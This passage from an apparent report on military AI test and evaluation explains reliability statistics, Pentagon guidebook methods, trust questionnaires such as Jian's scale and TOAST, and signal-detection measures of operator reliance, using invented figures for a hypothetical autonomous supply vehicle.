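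To measure both kinds of error, testers need situations whose difficulty they know in advance. Suppose the supply vehicle is tested on 1,000 stretches of track, of which 50 are beyond its ability. It stops correctly at 45 of the 50, a detection rate of 90%, and stops needlessly at 95 of the other 950, a false alarm rate of 10%. Even with these seemingly good rates, about two in three of its stops (95 of 140) are needless. Operators who have to deal with those stops may start telling it to carry on without checking the track first. Testers should always report the two rates together, because a vehicle that stopped at every stretch would have a perfect detection rate but deliver nothing.

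### How many runs are enough

A success rate from a small test is uncertain, and a simple formula shows how large the test has to be. Let R be the reliability that the team wants to demonstrate, meaning the chance that a single run succeeds. If the true chance is R and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. The team wants this to be so small that a vehicle below the standard would rarely pass by luck. For a confidence level C, the team requires Rⁿ to be no more than 1 − C, which gives:

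n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 99% reliability at 90% confidence, n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) = 229.1, so the team needs 230 runs without a failure. The formula gives these numbers of clean runs:

| Reliability to demonstrate | At 90% confidence | At 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | 14 |
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Higher reliability takes more testing to demonstrate. At 50 minutes a run, demonstrating 99.9% reliability at 90% confidence would take one vehicle 80 days of continuous driving. Range testing alone can therefore rarely support a claim that a serious accident will almost never happen.

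The 90% in the formula describes the test procedure, in which a vehicle that falls short of the standard has at most a 10% chance of passing. The chance that a vehicle which has passed meets the standard also depends on how good such vehicles tend to be, so it need not be 90%. If nearly every prototype is poor, many of those that pass will have passed by chance.

The formula can be rearranged to give the lowest reliability that n runs without a failure support, which is (1 − C)^(1/n) at confidence level C. The off-road vehicle that resumed driving after each of six maps demonstrated a reliability of only 68% at 90% confidence, if the six cases were independent.

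Most tests include some failures. Suppose the supply vehicle arrives on 18 of 20 night runs. The observed rate is 90%, but a vehicle with a lower true rate could do as well by chance. The lower bound at 90% confidence is the true rate at which a result at least this good would happen 10% of the time, which here is about 75%. So 18 out of 20 doesn't meet the brigade's requirement of 90% confidence that at least 80% of runs arrive. The earlier result of 19 out of 20 gives a lower bound of about 82%, which would be enough, but those runs were on dry tracks in daylight and the requirement is for darkness.

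The team can plan for failures by running a longer test that allows a fixed number of them. Each test below would demonstrate 80% reliability at 90% confidence. The last column shows how often a good vehicle, with a true arrival rate of 95%, would pass.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a 95% vehicle passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 57% |
| 1 | 18 | 77% |
| 2 | 25 | 87% |
| 3 | 32 | 93% |

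The 11-run test is the cheapest, but it would reject a good vehicle 43% of the time. A 32-run test costs three times as much and would reject a good vehicle 7% of the time. Both tests protect the commander equally against a bad vehicle, so the extra runs mainly reduce the program's risk of rejecting a good one.

The team has to choose one of these tests before testing starts. If a program office instead tries the 11-run test, extends it to 18 runs after a failure, then to 25, and so on, a vehicle with a true rate of exactly 80% would pass at one of the four stages about 19% of the time. That is nearly twice the risk the commander agreed to. Some tests are designed to allow repeated looks at the data, but they require stricter limits at each look.

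### What a test result covers

All this arithmetic assumes the test runs are a fair sample of the runs the vehicle will later make. Suppose the team completes 32 night runs, 26 on dry ground and 6 on mud, and the vehicle passes with 3 failures. If all three failures happened on mud, the result supports about 92% reliability on dry ground but only about 20% on mud. The combined figure applies to a month with the same mix of dry and wet nights, so a commander who relied on it in a rainier month would badly overestimate the vehicle's reliability.

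Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Two kinds of ground, two states of the radio link and two kinds of weather make eight combinations. Demonstrating 80% reliability in each, at 90% confidence, takes a total of at least 88 runs without a failure. Demonstrating 99% reliability at the same confidence takes at least 1,840. The team therefore has to choose the most important combinations to test, and should list the rest as untested.

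Runs also have to be independent. Twenty trips in one night, over the same track and with the same jammer, share most of the conditions that could cause a failure. If the vehicle can handle that night's mud on one trip, it will probably handle it on all twenty, so the twenty trips may provide little more information about mud than one would. Spreading the same number of runs over different nights, routes and vehicles provides more information.

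Simulation can supply thousands of runs at low cost, but they show how the simulated vehicle behaves, and the real one may behave differently. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recommends that test plans for military AI specify when and how much testers will use simulation and how they will validate it. For the supply vehicle, the team could first simulate the 32 real runs. If the simulation doesn't reproduce the failures on mud, its estimate for mud isn't very reliable, however many runs it is based on.

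The result also applies only to the software version tested. An update that improves how the vehicle detects rocks may change how it behaves at a ford. To decide how many tests to repeat, engineers can feed recorded sensor data from earlier runs to the old and new versions and compare their decisions. If the decisions match, much of the old evidence probably still applies. Where they differ, the recording can't show what would have happened next, because the new version would have driven somewhere else.

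Some systems change continuously as they learn. Chance and colleagues argue that most standards don't suit such systems because they assume fixed requirements and a process that ends with testing before deployment. They recommend monitoring these systems during operation to detect when they become untrustworthy. They also suggest combining evidence from different methods, such as mathematical proof, simulation and physical tests, and checking that the results agree. If three methods agree, an error in any one of them matters less, provided that they don't all share the same mistaken assumption.

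### Evidence from the Pentagon's guidebook

The Department of Defense guidebook describes several ways to organize testing to get usable evidence before a system is ready for every use. It gives no formula for how large a test should be, so a team has to combine these methods with calculations like those above.

The first is task-based certification, in which testers assess whether the system can perform mission-essential tasks in realistic scenarios, instead of passing or failing it on individual requirements. They break complex tasks into smaller ones, set measures such as accuracy, time and safety for each, and certify the system for limited work while it matures. Armies already train people this way. In March the team might certify the supply vehicle for dry tracks by day, and in May for darkness, while withholding a certificate for fords. This method fits the trust specification well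 because the certificate states the function and the conditions.

A vehicle can be certified for every part of a task and still not be reliable enough for the whole task. If a night run requires five subtasks in sequence, each with an independent 95% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 0.95⁵, or 77%, which is below the required 80%. The guidebook's operational and mission-based testing, in which the system works alongside crewed and uncrewed units under combined threats, helps to catch such shortfalls. The guidebook also acknowledges that realistic scenarios take time and money to build and that judging complex decisions can be subjective.

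Testers can use human performance standards, the measures by which an armed force already judges trained people, as a baseline that the machine should meet or exceed. For the supply vehicle, the obvious baseline is how often crewed trucks arrive when they use the same track at night. Suppose that is 92%. The brigade set its requirement lower, at 80%, because it had already allowed for the danger to a driver, and comparing the two figures makes that choice explicit.

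According to the guidebook, relevant standards may not exist, and some need expert interpretation. Another problem is that a driving test for people relies on what people have in common. An examiner who watches a person drive for an hour can assume that the driver will recognize a child in an unfamiliar coat. The examiner can't assume this about an autonomous vehicle, so passing the same test is weaker evidence of trustworthiness for the vehicle than for a person.

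Performance growth curves show whether a system is improving. Testers plot failures, losses of control or wrong decisions against time and fit a statistical model to predict when the system will be good enough. A common model assumes that total failures N grow as a power of testing time t, N = λt^β, where β below 1 means failures are becoming rarer. Suppose the vehicle fails 10 times in the first 50 hours and 16 times by hour 100. Doubling the time multiplied the failures by 1.6, so β = log₂(1.6) = 0.68. The current mean time between failures is 100 / (16 × 0.68), or about 9 hours. A 95% chance of finishing a 50-minute run requires a mean time between failures of about 16 hours, which the model predicts the vehicle will reach after a total of nearly 600 hours of testing.

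A program manager can use that forecast to decide whether to wait, spend more or change the design. But two data points aren't enough to show whether the model is right, and the guidebook cautions that most such models ignore changes in the environment. If the team tested on mud for the first 50 hours and on dry ground for the next 50, the curve would show improvement even if the system hadn't changed. A growth curve can therefore justify scheduling an acceptance test, but it can't replace one.

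Runtime assurance surrounds the autonomous software with a fixed-rule monitor that can take control from it. For the supply vehicle, the monitor might stop the motors whenever the vehicle comes within a metre of the edge of the cleared lane. The monitor lets testers try risky situations they would otherwise avoid. Its log is also evidence, because each activation marks a moment when the software was about to break a safety rule. Testers can use the log to distinguish a vehicle that arrives on 30 of 32 runs with 40 activations from one that does so with none.

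The monitor is easier to verify than the software it watches because its rules are few and fixed. Chance and colleagues note that some researchers consider full proof before deployment impossible for complex autonomous systems, which makes checks during operation necessary. The guidebook lists several drawbacks, including more complex software, extra computing, additional verification and the difficulty of defining the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. A monitor can also share a weakness with the system it protects. If both get their position from the same satellite signal and the enemy falsifies it, the vehicle can leave the lane while the monitor records no violation. Even when the monitor stops the vehicle safely, the ammunition is not delivered.

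Another approach is to score how a program developed the system. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) of MITRE propose a trustworthiness metric made from checklists of development choices. One item asks whether the program defined the hardware's performance limits. If so, testers should test to those limits, and if not, they should test the hardware until it fails. The metric is useful before any vehicle exists because it directs scarce test time to the likely gaps. A high score is only indirect evidence of trustworthiness, though, since a program can follow every recommended practice and still build a vehicle that gets stuck in mud.

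### Guidance for lethal weapons

In 2023, the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to work on measuring the trustworthiness of weapons. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) says the centre aims to find methods to assure that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people and machines interact. In April 2025, Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published the centre's guidebook on lethal autonomous weapons. According to a research note, *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), the guidebook covers developing, testing and validating weapons that contain machine learning models, and addresses both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust.

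A second note, *Expanded Vocabulary Research* (2026), says the guidebook is meant to supply evidence for assurance and develop measures of calibrated trust. Such measures need data on both how well the weapon performs and how far its operator trusts it, collected under the same conditions.

### Two metrics from a simulated minefield

Engineering students at the University of Virginia tried to build measures of trust into a system that has to act on uncertain information. Durham's *Trusted Artificial Intelligence in Life-Critical and High-Risk Environments* describes the project, which he and four teammates completed in 2025. They simulated a minefield scanned by aerial drones, with an AI model and a human evaluator as detectors. Both detectors were imperfect, and environmental conditions affected them differently. The system used confidence in the detections to route vehicles and troops.

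The team introduced two metrics. The Accuracy Avoidance Ratio evaluates the route, and a lower value indicates that the system kept away from areas of low confidence. Scanned Cell Confidence evaluates where the drones scan, and a higher value indicates that the system chose more valuable places. In its summary, the team reports both metrics as percentages and explains how to interpret them, but gives no formulas.

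In a simplified version of such metrics, which is not the team's own calculation, the field is divided into square cells, each with a confidence that its label, mined or clear, is correct. If a route crosses 40 cells and 12 of them are below a chosen confidence level, its avoidance ratio is 12/40, or 30%. If the drone scans five cells and the confidence in their labels afterward is 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, the scanned-cell score is the average, 70%. An operator could watch both numbers during a mission and ask for more scanning before sending anyone forward.

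The students compared an agent that learned where to scan by trial and error with detection by AI alone and by people alone, each using two scanning strategies. The learning agent scored best on both metrics, with an Accuracy Avoidance Ratio of 41.37% and a Scanned Cell Confidence of 39.6%. It had the lowest rate of mines per step, at 17.4%, compared with 21.63% for the worst method. Its results also varied the least, but it took about three times as long as the fastest method.

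However, another method encountered fewer mines on average than the learning agent and still scored worse on both trust metrics. The metrics may have captured something useful, such as consistency or a sensible choice of where to look, but a commander who ranked the methods by them alone would not have chosen the one that encountered the fewest mines. The simulation also has the same limits as any confidence-based measure. If a detector is confidently wrong about wet soil, a route through wet soil will look well chosen. Before using either metric in the field, engineers would need to bury dummy mines in real ground and check whether better scores correspond to fewer mine encounters.

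## Asking operators how much they trust it

Arrival rates and minefield scores measure a vehicle's performance, but an operator can distrust a vehicle that performs well. The most direct way to find out is to ask. In a typical trust questionnaire, people read statements such as "I am confident in the system" and rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Testers reverse the ratings of negative statements, so that a 6 for "I am wary of the system" counts as a 2, and then average all the ratings into a score.

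Such statements are easy to write, and many people have written them. Razin and Alexander warn that published trust surveys vary widely in the evidence that they are reliable, valid and usable. A test team therefore needs to know how to check a questionnaire, whether it borrows one or writes its own. All figures for the supply vehicle are again invented.

### Writing the questions

Writing survey items, which are the individual statements or questions, starts with defining what they should measure. Suppose the brigade wants to measure how willing its operators are to let the supply vehicle deliver at night. A first draft might include "The vehicle is fast and safe." This item is double-barrelled, which means it combines two questions, so an operator who finds the vehicle safe but slow can't answer it. "I understand how the vehicle chooses a route" is clearer, but an operator may understand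 the vehicle well and distrust it for that reason. "I would send the vehicle tonight even if a crewed truck were free" is closer to the definition.

The next step is to show the draft to people who know the subject. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues did this in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) with a survey on whether users find a machine's explanations satisfying. At a meeting sponsored by DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, 35 people rated each of nine items as essential, useful or unnecessary. The only negative item, which stated that an explanation contained irrelevant details, confused many of them, and the final version leaves it out. Negative items help catch people who agree with everything, but they are easier to misread.

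Items that name the machine and the task may produce clearer answers than items about "the system". Lee (2025) tried this in *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, using a survey of "responsivity", which concerns how well an AI system supports people's work in a particular setting. In pilot data, the contextual wording made the answers easier to interpret, and the more responsive system scored higher. Lee also found signs that some participants had copied and pasted their answers.

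*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) points out that researchers can easily undermine a validated survey by altering parts of it. If the brigade takes a published survey, replaces "the system" with "the supply vehicle" and drops three items that seem silly for a truck, the evidence that the original is valid may not apply to the new version.

### Checking the answers

Testers then give the draft to a sample of people and examine how the answers relate to one another. Internal consistency is the degree to which people who give a high rating to one item also give high ratings to the rest. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r between them, and with similar variation in each item, it is:

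α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a scale's items have an average correlation of 0.5 with each other, alpha is 0.92 for twelve items and 0.75 for three. Researchers commonly look for at least 0.7. A high alpha is evidence that the items have something in common, but not that they measure trust, since twelve rewordings of "The vehicle is fast" would also have a high alpha.

Factor analysis shows whether the items form one group or several. Suppose operators answer six items, three about whether the vehicle arrives and three about whether it keeps people safe. If every pair of items has a correlation of 0.7, a single underlying opinion, or factor, could explain most of the pattern. If the correlation is 0.7 within each group of three but only 0.2 between items from different groups, an operator's answers about arrival are a poor guide to his answers about safety, and it takes two factors to describe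 what he thinks.

The software reports this as eigenvalues, which show how many items' worth of variation each factor accounts for. In the first case, one eigenvalue is 4.5 and the other five are 0.3 each. In the second, they are 3.0, 1.8 and four values of 0.3. A common rule is to keep only factors with eigenvalues above 1, because a factor below that explains less variation than a single item. This rule gives one factor in the first case and two in the second, where the two together account for 4.8/6, or 80%, of the variation. The software also reports loadings, which show how strongly each item is tied to each factor. The analyst names each factor by reading the items that load on it, so the names depend on judgement.

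Trust questionnaires are only useful if people read the items. A tired soldier who circles 4 for every item would otherwise be recorded as having moderate trust. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, pooled 604 questionnaires from six US Army studies and discarded 101. They removed questionnaires that were incomplete, came from research staff standing in for missing participants, had the same answer to all 12 items, had contradictory answers or were completed in under six seconds.

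The most important check compares questionnaire scores with outside evidence. Scores should fall when the machine gets worse, and people with higher scores should rely on it more when they have a real choice. Few trust surveys have passed the second test.

### Jian's scale and its later tests

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed the best-known trust survey by studying how people relate words to trust. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), they objected that earlier surveys rested on their designers' theories, and sought to base theirs on evidence. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped choose the words. Then 120 people at a university rated how closely 96 words related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people each judged the similarity of all 435 pairs of the 30 most relevant words. The researchers grouped the words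 that people considered similar and turned the groups into 12 items. For example, "cruel" and "harm" led to an item about a harmful or injurious outcome. The survey appeared in a journal in 2000.

None of these participants rated an actual machine. *Trust in Automation* (HRI Scale Database, 2025), a review from George Mason University, says it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished items before publication. The reviewers found no definition of trust in the 2000 paper and no test of reliability or validity. The survey meets 46% of their guidelines, compared with 77% for a survey of human–robot trust that the HRI Scale Database reviewed in 2024. These percentages measure how well developers built and documented a survey, so later research can make up for a low score.

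Some of that research has been favourable. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tested the survey in two studies. In each, 270 Americans read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car, that either worked well or badly, or behaved with or without integrity. The survey's alpha was 0.94. Scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better versions, a very large difference. Together with a few other variables, the scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's stated intentions to use the application. But participants reported their trust and their intentions in one sitting, and people tend to keep such answers consistent. They had also only read about the application, so the result is much weaker evidence about what they would do with a real one.

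Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because people's ratings of the words correlated at −0.95. Later analyses of people's answers about machines reached a different result. In 2008, Spain and colleagues had 60 students complete the survey after working with an automated aid, and found that two related factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers best. Wright and colleagues found the same two factors among 91 participants. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because "confident" and "suspicious" are opposites in meaning, but an operator can be confident that the vehicle will arrive and suspicious of what it will do near the trench. The second factor may also partly reflect how people respond to negative wording, since all five distrust items are negative and come first.

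Testers should report the trust and distrust factors separately. If an operator rates all seven trust items and all five distrust items at 6, his overall score is 4.3 once the distrust items are reverse-scored. An operator with no opinion who answers 4 throughout scores 4.0. The scores are nearly the same, but the first operator has a specific worry that someone should ask about.

Absolute scores also need caution because the survey is skewed toward positive ratings, as Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*. The mix of trust and distrust items could contribute, because someone who answers 7 to everything scores 4.5, above the midpoint of 4. A score of 5 is therefore weak evidence that a platoon trusts its vehicle. A fall from 5 to 4 between two surveys is more informative, since the bias should affect both about equally.

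Individual items also have problems. Hoffman and colleagues complain that the first four seem to cover the same thing, and that nobody has explained what it would mean for a machine to have integrity. The last item, "I am familiar with the system", fits poorly with the others in Wright and colleagues' data. It can also mislead, because an operator who has had to recover a vehicle repeatedly may be very familiar with it without trusting it.

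### Schaefer's scale and TOAST

Kristin Schaefer's 2013 survey was designed for people who work alongside robots. For each of about 40 items, they estimate the percentage of the time that the robot will do something, such as follow directions, make sensible decisions or warn people of danger. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the items form two factors, ability and performance.

Percentages let a tester compare some answers with the machine's record, for example by subtracting the vehicle's arrival rate from an operator's estimate of how often it functions successfully. A rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't allow this. But percentages suit some items badly. Hoffman and colleagues question the value of asking what percentage of the time a machine acts consistently. Several other items, such as whether the machine is friendly, conscious or lifelike, treat it as a person, and it is hard to say what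 "conscious 40% of the time" would mean even for a robot teammate.

Wojton, Porter and colleagues introduced the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) in 2020. They tested it on military-affiliated and civilian samples and found two factors in both. Four items, such as "I understand the system's limitations", concern understanding, and five, such as "The system performs consistently", concern performance. Scores on the two factors predicted scores on related measures.

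Testers should report the two factors separately here too. An operator who knows exactly how the vehicle fails in mud might rate the understanding items at 7 and the performance items at 2. His average of 4.2 would look like mild approval. The understanding items also measure how well people think they understand the system, and they may be mistaken. Unlike Jian's survey, TOAST has no items about deceit or integrity. Truck operators may welcome the omission, but a tester who needs to know whether soldiers expect a weapon to follow the rules of engagement would have to ask separately.

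A follow-up experiment by the institute that developed TOAST tested it against people's choices. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, recruited 294 people online to sort bullets from empty casings. An automated assistant called Helper could do the sorting, and it was 90% accurate for half the participants and 60% accurate for the rest. Participants first decided item by item whether to let Helper sort. They then decided for blocks of four items, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for a mistake. They completed TOAST before training and after each stage.

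The scores responded to performance. After the first stage, they fell among people with the 60% Helper and stayed about the same among those with the 90% Helper. After the second stage, they fell in both groups although Helper was as accurate as before, so a lower score doesn't prove that the machine has become worse. The penalties may have lowered trust, or people may have disliked giving up control over four items at once.

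The survey is meant to predict what users will do, but the final scores had almost no correlation with reliance (−0.03). However, Porter and Fealing measured reliance in an odd way, using the slope of each person's choices, meaning how much more often the person took over as the penalty rose. Someone who nearly always used Helper and someone who almost never did would both have a slope near zero. Porter and Fealing also suggest that the random order of the penalties may have obscured a link. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that TOAST scores are unrelated to reliance, but it also doesn't support their claim that wide use of the survey would help predict whether users accept a system.

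| | Jian and colleagues | Schaefer | TOAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 12, rated 1 to 7 | About 40, answered as a percentage of the time | 9, rated 1 to 7 |
| Factors | Intended as one; later analyses find trust and distrust | Ability and performance | Understanding and performance |
| People behind the evidence | University members rated words; students, Army study participants and online volunteers later rated machines | Mostly civilians or young service members, according to Mezzacappa and colleagues | Military-affiliated and civilian samples; online volunteers |
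| Known weaknesses | Skewed toward positive ratings; weak familiarity item | Long; treats the machine as a person | Nothing on integrity; no link to reliance in one experiment |

### Short or long, one factor or several

Razin and Alexander advise using a single-factor survey when a tester needs to know only whether people trust the system, and a multi-factor one when the tester also needs to know why. If the company commander is deciding whether his operators are ready for night deliveries, one overall score may be enough. If that score is low and he has to choose between retraining the operators and returning the vehicle to its maker, he needs separate scores for understanding and performance.

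Longer surveys give more detail but interrupt operators more. Razin and Alexander recommend short surveys during a task or when people have to answer many times, and long ones before and after tasks or between missions. Too many questions tire people and lower the quality of their answers. An operator who supervises ten runs a month would give 120 answers if asked twelve items after every run. Asking three items after every run, plus the full twelve at the start and end of the month, would reduce that to 54.

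A shorter survey gives a less precise score. The typical error in one person's score is the standard deviation of scores multiplied by √(1 − α). If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the error is about 0.28 points for the twelve-item survey, with an alpha of 0.92, and 0.5 points for the three-item one, with an alpha of 0.75. On the three-item survey, a half-point drop after one bad night could therefore be noise, but a drop that lasts for five runs probably isn't.

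A team that needs a short survey can often use an existing one. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* presents a three-item version of Jian's survey, which detected changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intentions much as the full version did. Using it is safer than asking a single untested question that the team wrote itself.

Another reason for the brigade to borrow a survey is that it has too few operators to develop its own. A common rule is to have at least ten people per item, so a 12-item draft needs 120 people. The brigade has six operators, and no statistical method can find reliable factors in six people's answers. It can still ask its own question about the crewed truck, but it should report those answers as given instead of adding them to the borrowed survey's score.

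The timing of a survey also affects what it measures. In Porter and Fealing's experiment, people took about 15 trials on average to settle into a steady pattern of reliance, and 12% never did. A survey after an operator's first run mostly records what he had already heard about the vehicle. Hoffman and colleagues criticize existing surveys for treating trust as a fixed state to be measured once, at the end, and recommend repeating the measurement to see how trust develops.

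### An Army survey for armed robots

None of these surveys was written for soldiers in combat. Mezzacappa and colleagues, who work at an Army research laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, argue that general survey items miss what is particular about trusting a weapon in battle, and that most of the people used to validate the surveys had little military experience. Their laboratory took on developing a better measure for CaTE, the Pentagon's centre for measuring calibrated trust, which Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped to launch. At the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI.

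The laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six kinds of event:

| Event | Soldiers | What they did | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Played through two attacks with no robots, then with the armed drones and four-legged robots projected for 2030 and 2040 | Hear how soldiers think about such weapons and try out a first survey |
| Live drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures | Record trust after each demonstration |
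| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought with a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot | Measure performance and reliance, and see how trust varies with the degree of autonomy |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Trained on new systems and fought mock battles over three weeks, by day and night | Follow trust from before training to the last mission |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used networked sensors and weapons in platoon exercises | Measure trust in a four-legged robot and in AI mission-planning software |
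| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from a drone; 6 trained with an armed four-legged robot | Measure trust before and after hands-on use of real weapons |

The researchers reused the terrain and scenarios from the table-top exercise in the virtual environment, and added errors that operators and machines had made in the field. They also spent a month with the units in the force-on-force exercises, where commanders wore audio recorders and operators wore body cameras. In 2025 they were still analysing the recordings.

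The live-fire event shows how hard it is to run a controlled experiment with new weapons. The researchers split the 18 drone users into three groups whose drones performed with different levels of success, to see whether trust followed performance. The trial ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users could adjust its sights and finish a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the loss of the drones an important data point on trust. That is fair, since soldiers will judge a weapon partly by how often it breaks. But if soldiers in the most successful group also saw their drone fail, the breakdowns may have reduced the difference between the groups.

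The laboratory consulted experts at West Point, including a major and a senior sergeant, when writing the survey. Soldiers stated whether they would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy" (a fellow soldier) for actions that could get people killed, and explained why. The actions included staying concealed, avoiding fire on friendly troops, giving covering fire, guarding a flank and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision. The survey combined ratings from 1 to 5, true-or-false questions and short written answers.

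The comparison is a good idea because it gives every soldier a concrete alternative, as the crewed truck does for the supply vehicle. But a soldier who thinks poorly of his squad may prefer the robot without trusting it, and his preference could change when a better soldier joins.

A factor analysis of answers from the virtual, force-on-force and engineering events produced four factors. The first concerned whether the device works and follows the mission plan, the second whether it is negligent or dangerous, and the third how it compares with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust but, strangely, had negative loadings. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the survey "may not be a clear measure of trust". They suspected that confusing or double-barrelled questions were part of the cause, and planned to use the result to improve later versions.

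Questions about trust formed a group separate from those about whether the device works and whether it is dangerous. This is more troubling than a minus sign, which alone would not be a problem because reversing every sign in a factor gives an equally good solution. Soldiers may have read the questions in different ways, or trust in a weapon may really differ from a judgement of its performance, as the distinction between capability trust and other kinds would suggest. The analysis can't show which explanation is right.

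An odd factor could also be an artifact of the data. The three events involved at most 67 soldiers, enough for six items under the ten-to-one rule. Some soldiers answered several times, which adds less information than answers from new people. The soldiers also rated different machines. If drones worked well and planning software worked badly, ratings on some items would rise and fall together because of the machines, whatever the structure of the soldiers' trust.

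The study is good evidence that expert advice and realistic questions don't guarantee a valid survey. The items came from experienced soldiers and concerned real combat tasks, and most readers would probably have thought they measured trust. Only a statistical check raised doubts, and most units that write their own questionnaires never run one. But the result concerns an early draft of one survey, so it doesn't show that questionnaires can't measure soldiers' trust, or that the older surveys would do better in battle.

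A more decisive test would compare soldiers' answers with what they did. The virtual-environment event recorded both for 26 soldiers. With so few people, chance could plausibly explain a correlation weaker than about 0.39, so the comparison could reveal a strong link between stated trust and reliance but would probably miss a weak one.

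## Observing whether operators rely on it

A soldier who says he trusts a robot may still keep his hand on the controls, so testers also record what operators do. These records are only indirect evidence of trust, because trust influences reliance but does not determine it, as Wojton, Vickers and colleagues note in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a 2021 briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses. Bodily signals such as gaze and heart rate are even harder to interpret, because many things besides trust affect them. All figures for the supply vehicle are again invented.

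### What else could explain the behaviour

Each common sign of trust or distrust has other possible causes:

| What the tester sees | What it may mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator accepts advice | He thinks it is sound | He has no time to check it, has orders to follow it or has no other option |
| He overrides the system | He doubts its decision | Orders require it, or he is used to driving |
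| He checks its work | He suspects errors | A checklist requires it, or he has time to spare |
| He delays handing over control | He hesitates to depend on it | He can't find the right menu, or another task comes first |
| He chooses manual control | He trusts himself more | The autonomous mode is slower, or he wants practice |
| He looks at it often | He expects it to fail | The display is hard to read, or he has nothing else to watch |
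| His heart beats faster | He fears a failure | He is busy, hot or under fire |

A tester can separate these explanations by varying one of them and keeping the machine the same. Suppose an operator accepts 80% of the supply vehicle's route changes when he supervises one vehicle and 95% when he supervises three. If the vehicles and routes are alike, the extra 15 points probably come from workload rather than trust.

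A tester can detect habit and inattention more easily by changing the default. For example, the vehicle might take a detour unless the operator objects within 30 seconds, and 90% of detours go ahead. If the vehicle instead waits for the operator to press a button, perhaps only 70% do. In that case, some detours under the first rule went ahead without the operator having decided to accept them.

To interpret delays, the tester needs to compare them with the time operators take to use a control that nobody distrusts, such as the headlight switch. Suppose that between operators' first and fourth weeks, the time they take to hand over driving falls from 25 seconds to 9, and the time they take to switch on the headlights falls from 20 seconds to 4. Handing over driving takes 5 seconds longer than switching on the headlights in both weeks, so the faster handover mostly reflects operators learning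 where the buttons are, not growing trust.

The team needs better records to account for operators who take over because they were ordered to, or who use the vehicle because they have no alternative. If the company requires a takeover at every ford, a route with four fords produces four takeovers whatever the operator thinks of the vehicle. The team should mark these takeovers in the log and leave them out of the count. It can also run exercises in which a crewed truck is available on some nights, chosen at random, and record how often operators still send the autonomous vehicle.

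### Reliance when the system is right and when it is wrong

Even when operators have a free choice, their overall rate of reliance can mislead. Suppose two operators each make 100 decisions about whether to rely on a system that is right 80 times and wrong 20 times:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Relies when the system is right | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Relies when the system is wrong | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
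| Relies overall | 80% | 80% |
| Makes the correct choice | 92 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

Operators A and B both rely on the system 80% of the time, and it is right 80% of the time, so both look calibrated. But A can tell good outputs from bad ones and B can't. If B had accepted every output, he would have made 80 correct choices out of 100 instead of 68, so his judgement makes the results worse.

The difference appears when the tester splits reliance into two conditional rates. Let H be the share of right outputs that the operator relies on, and F the share of wrong ones. For A, H = 76/80 = 95% and F = 4/20 = 20%. For B, H = 64/80 = 80% and F = 16/20 = 80%. If the system is right with probability p, the overall rate is:

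reliance = pH + (1 − p)F

When p is 0.8, many pairs of H and F give an overall acceptance rate of 80%. An operator who accepts every right output and rejects every wrong one (H = 100%, F = 0%) has the same rate as one who accepts every wrong output and rejects a quarter of the right ones (H = 75%, F = 100%).

Signal-detection theory, which engineers first developed for picking out radar targets from noise, combines the two rates into one measure of discernment. The theory assumes that each output gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. These impressions vary, but right outputs make a better impression on average. The operator relies on any output whose impression is above his personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong outputs, measured in standard deviations:

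d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 because half the curve lies below its middle. For A, d′ = 1.64 − (−0.84), or about 2.5. For B, d′ = 0.84 − 0.84 = 0, so his choices don't depend on whether the system is right.

This measure separates how well an operator spots errors from how willing he is to rely on the system in general. Suppose A sees a vehicle roll into a ravine and raises his threshold for relying on the system by one standard deviation. He now relies on about 59 of the 80 right outputs and 1 of the 20 wrong ones. His overall reliance drops from 80% to 60%, but his sensitivity is still 2.5. He is more cautious but no worse at spotting errors, so training him to recognize them would not address the drop in reliance.

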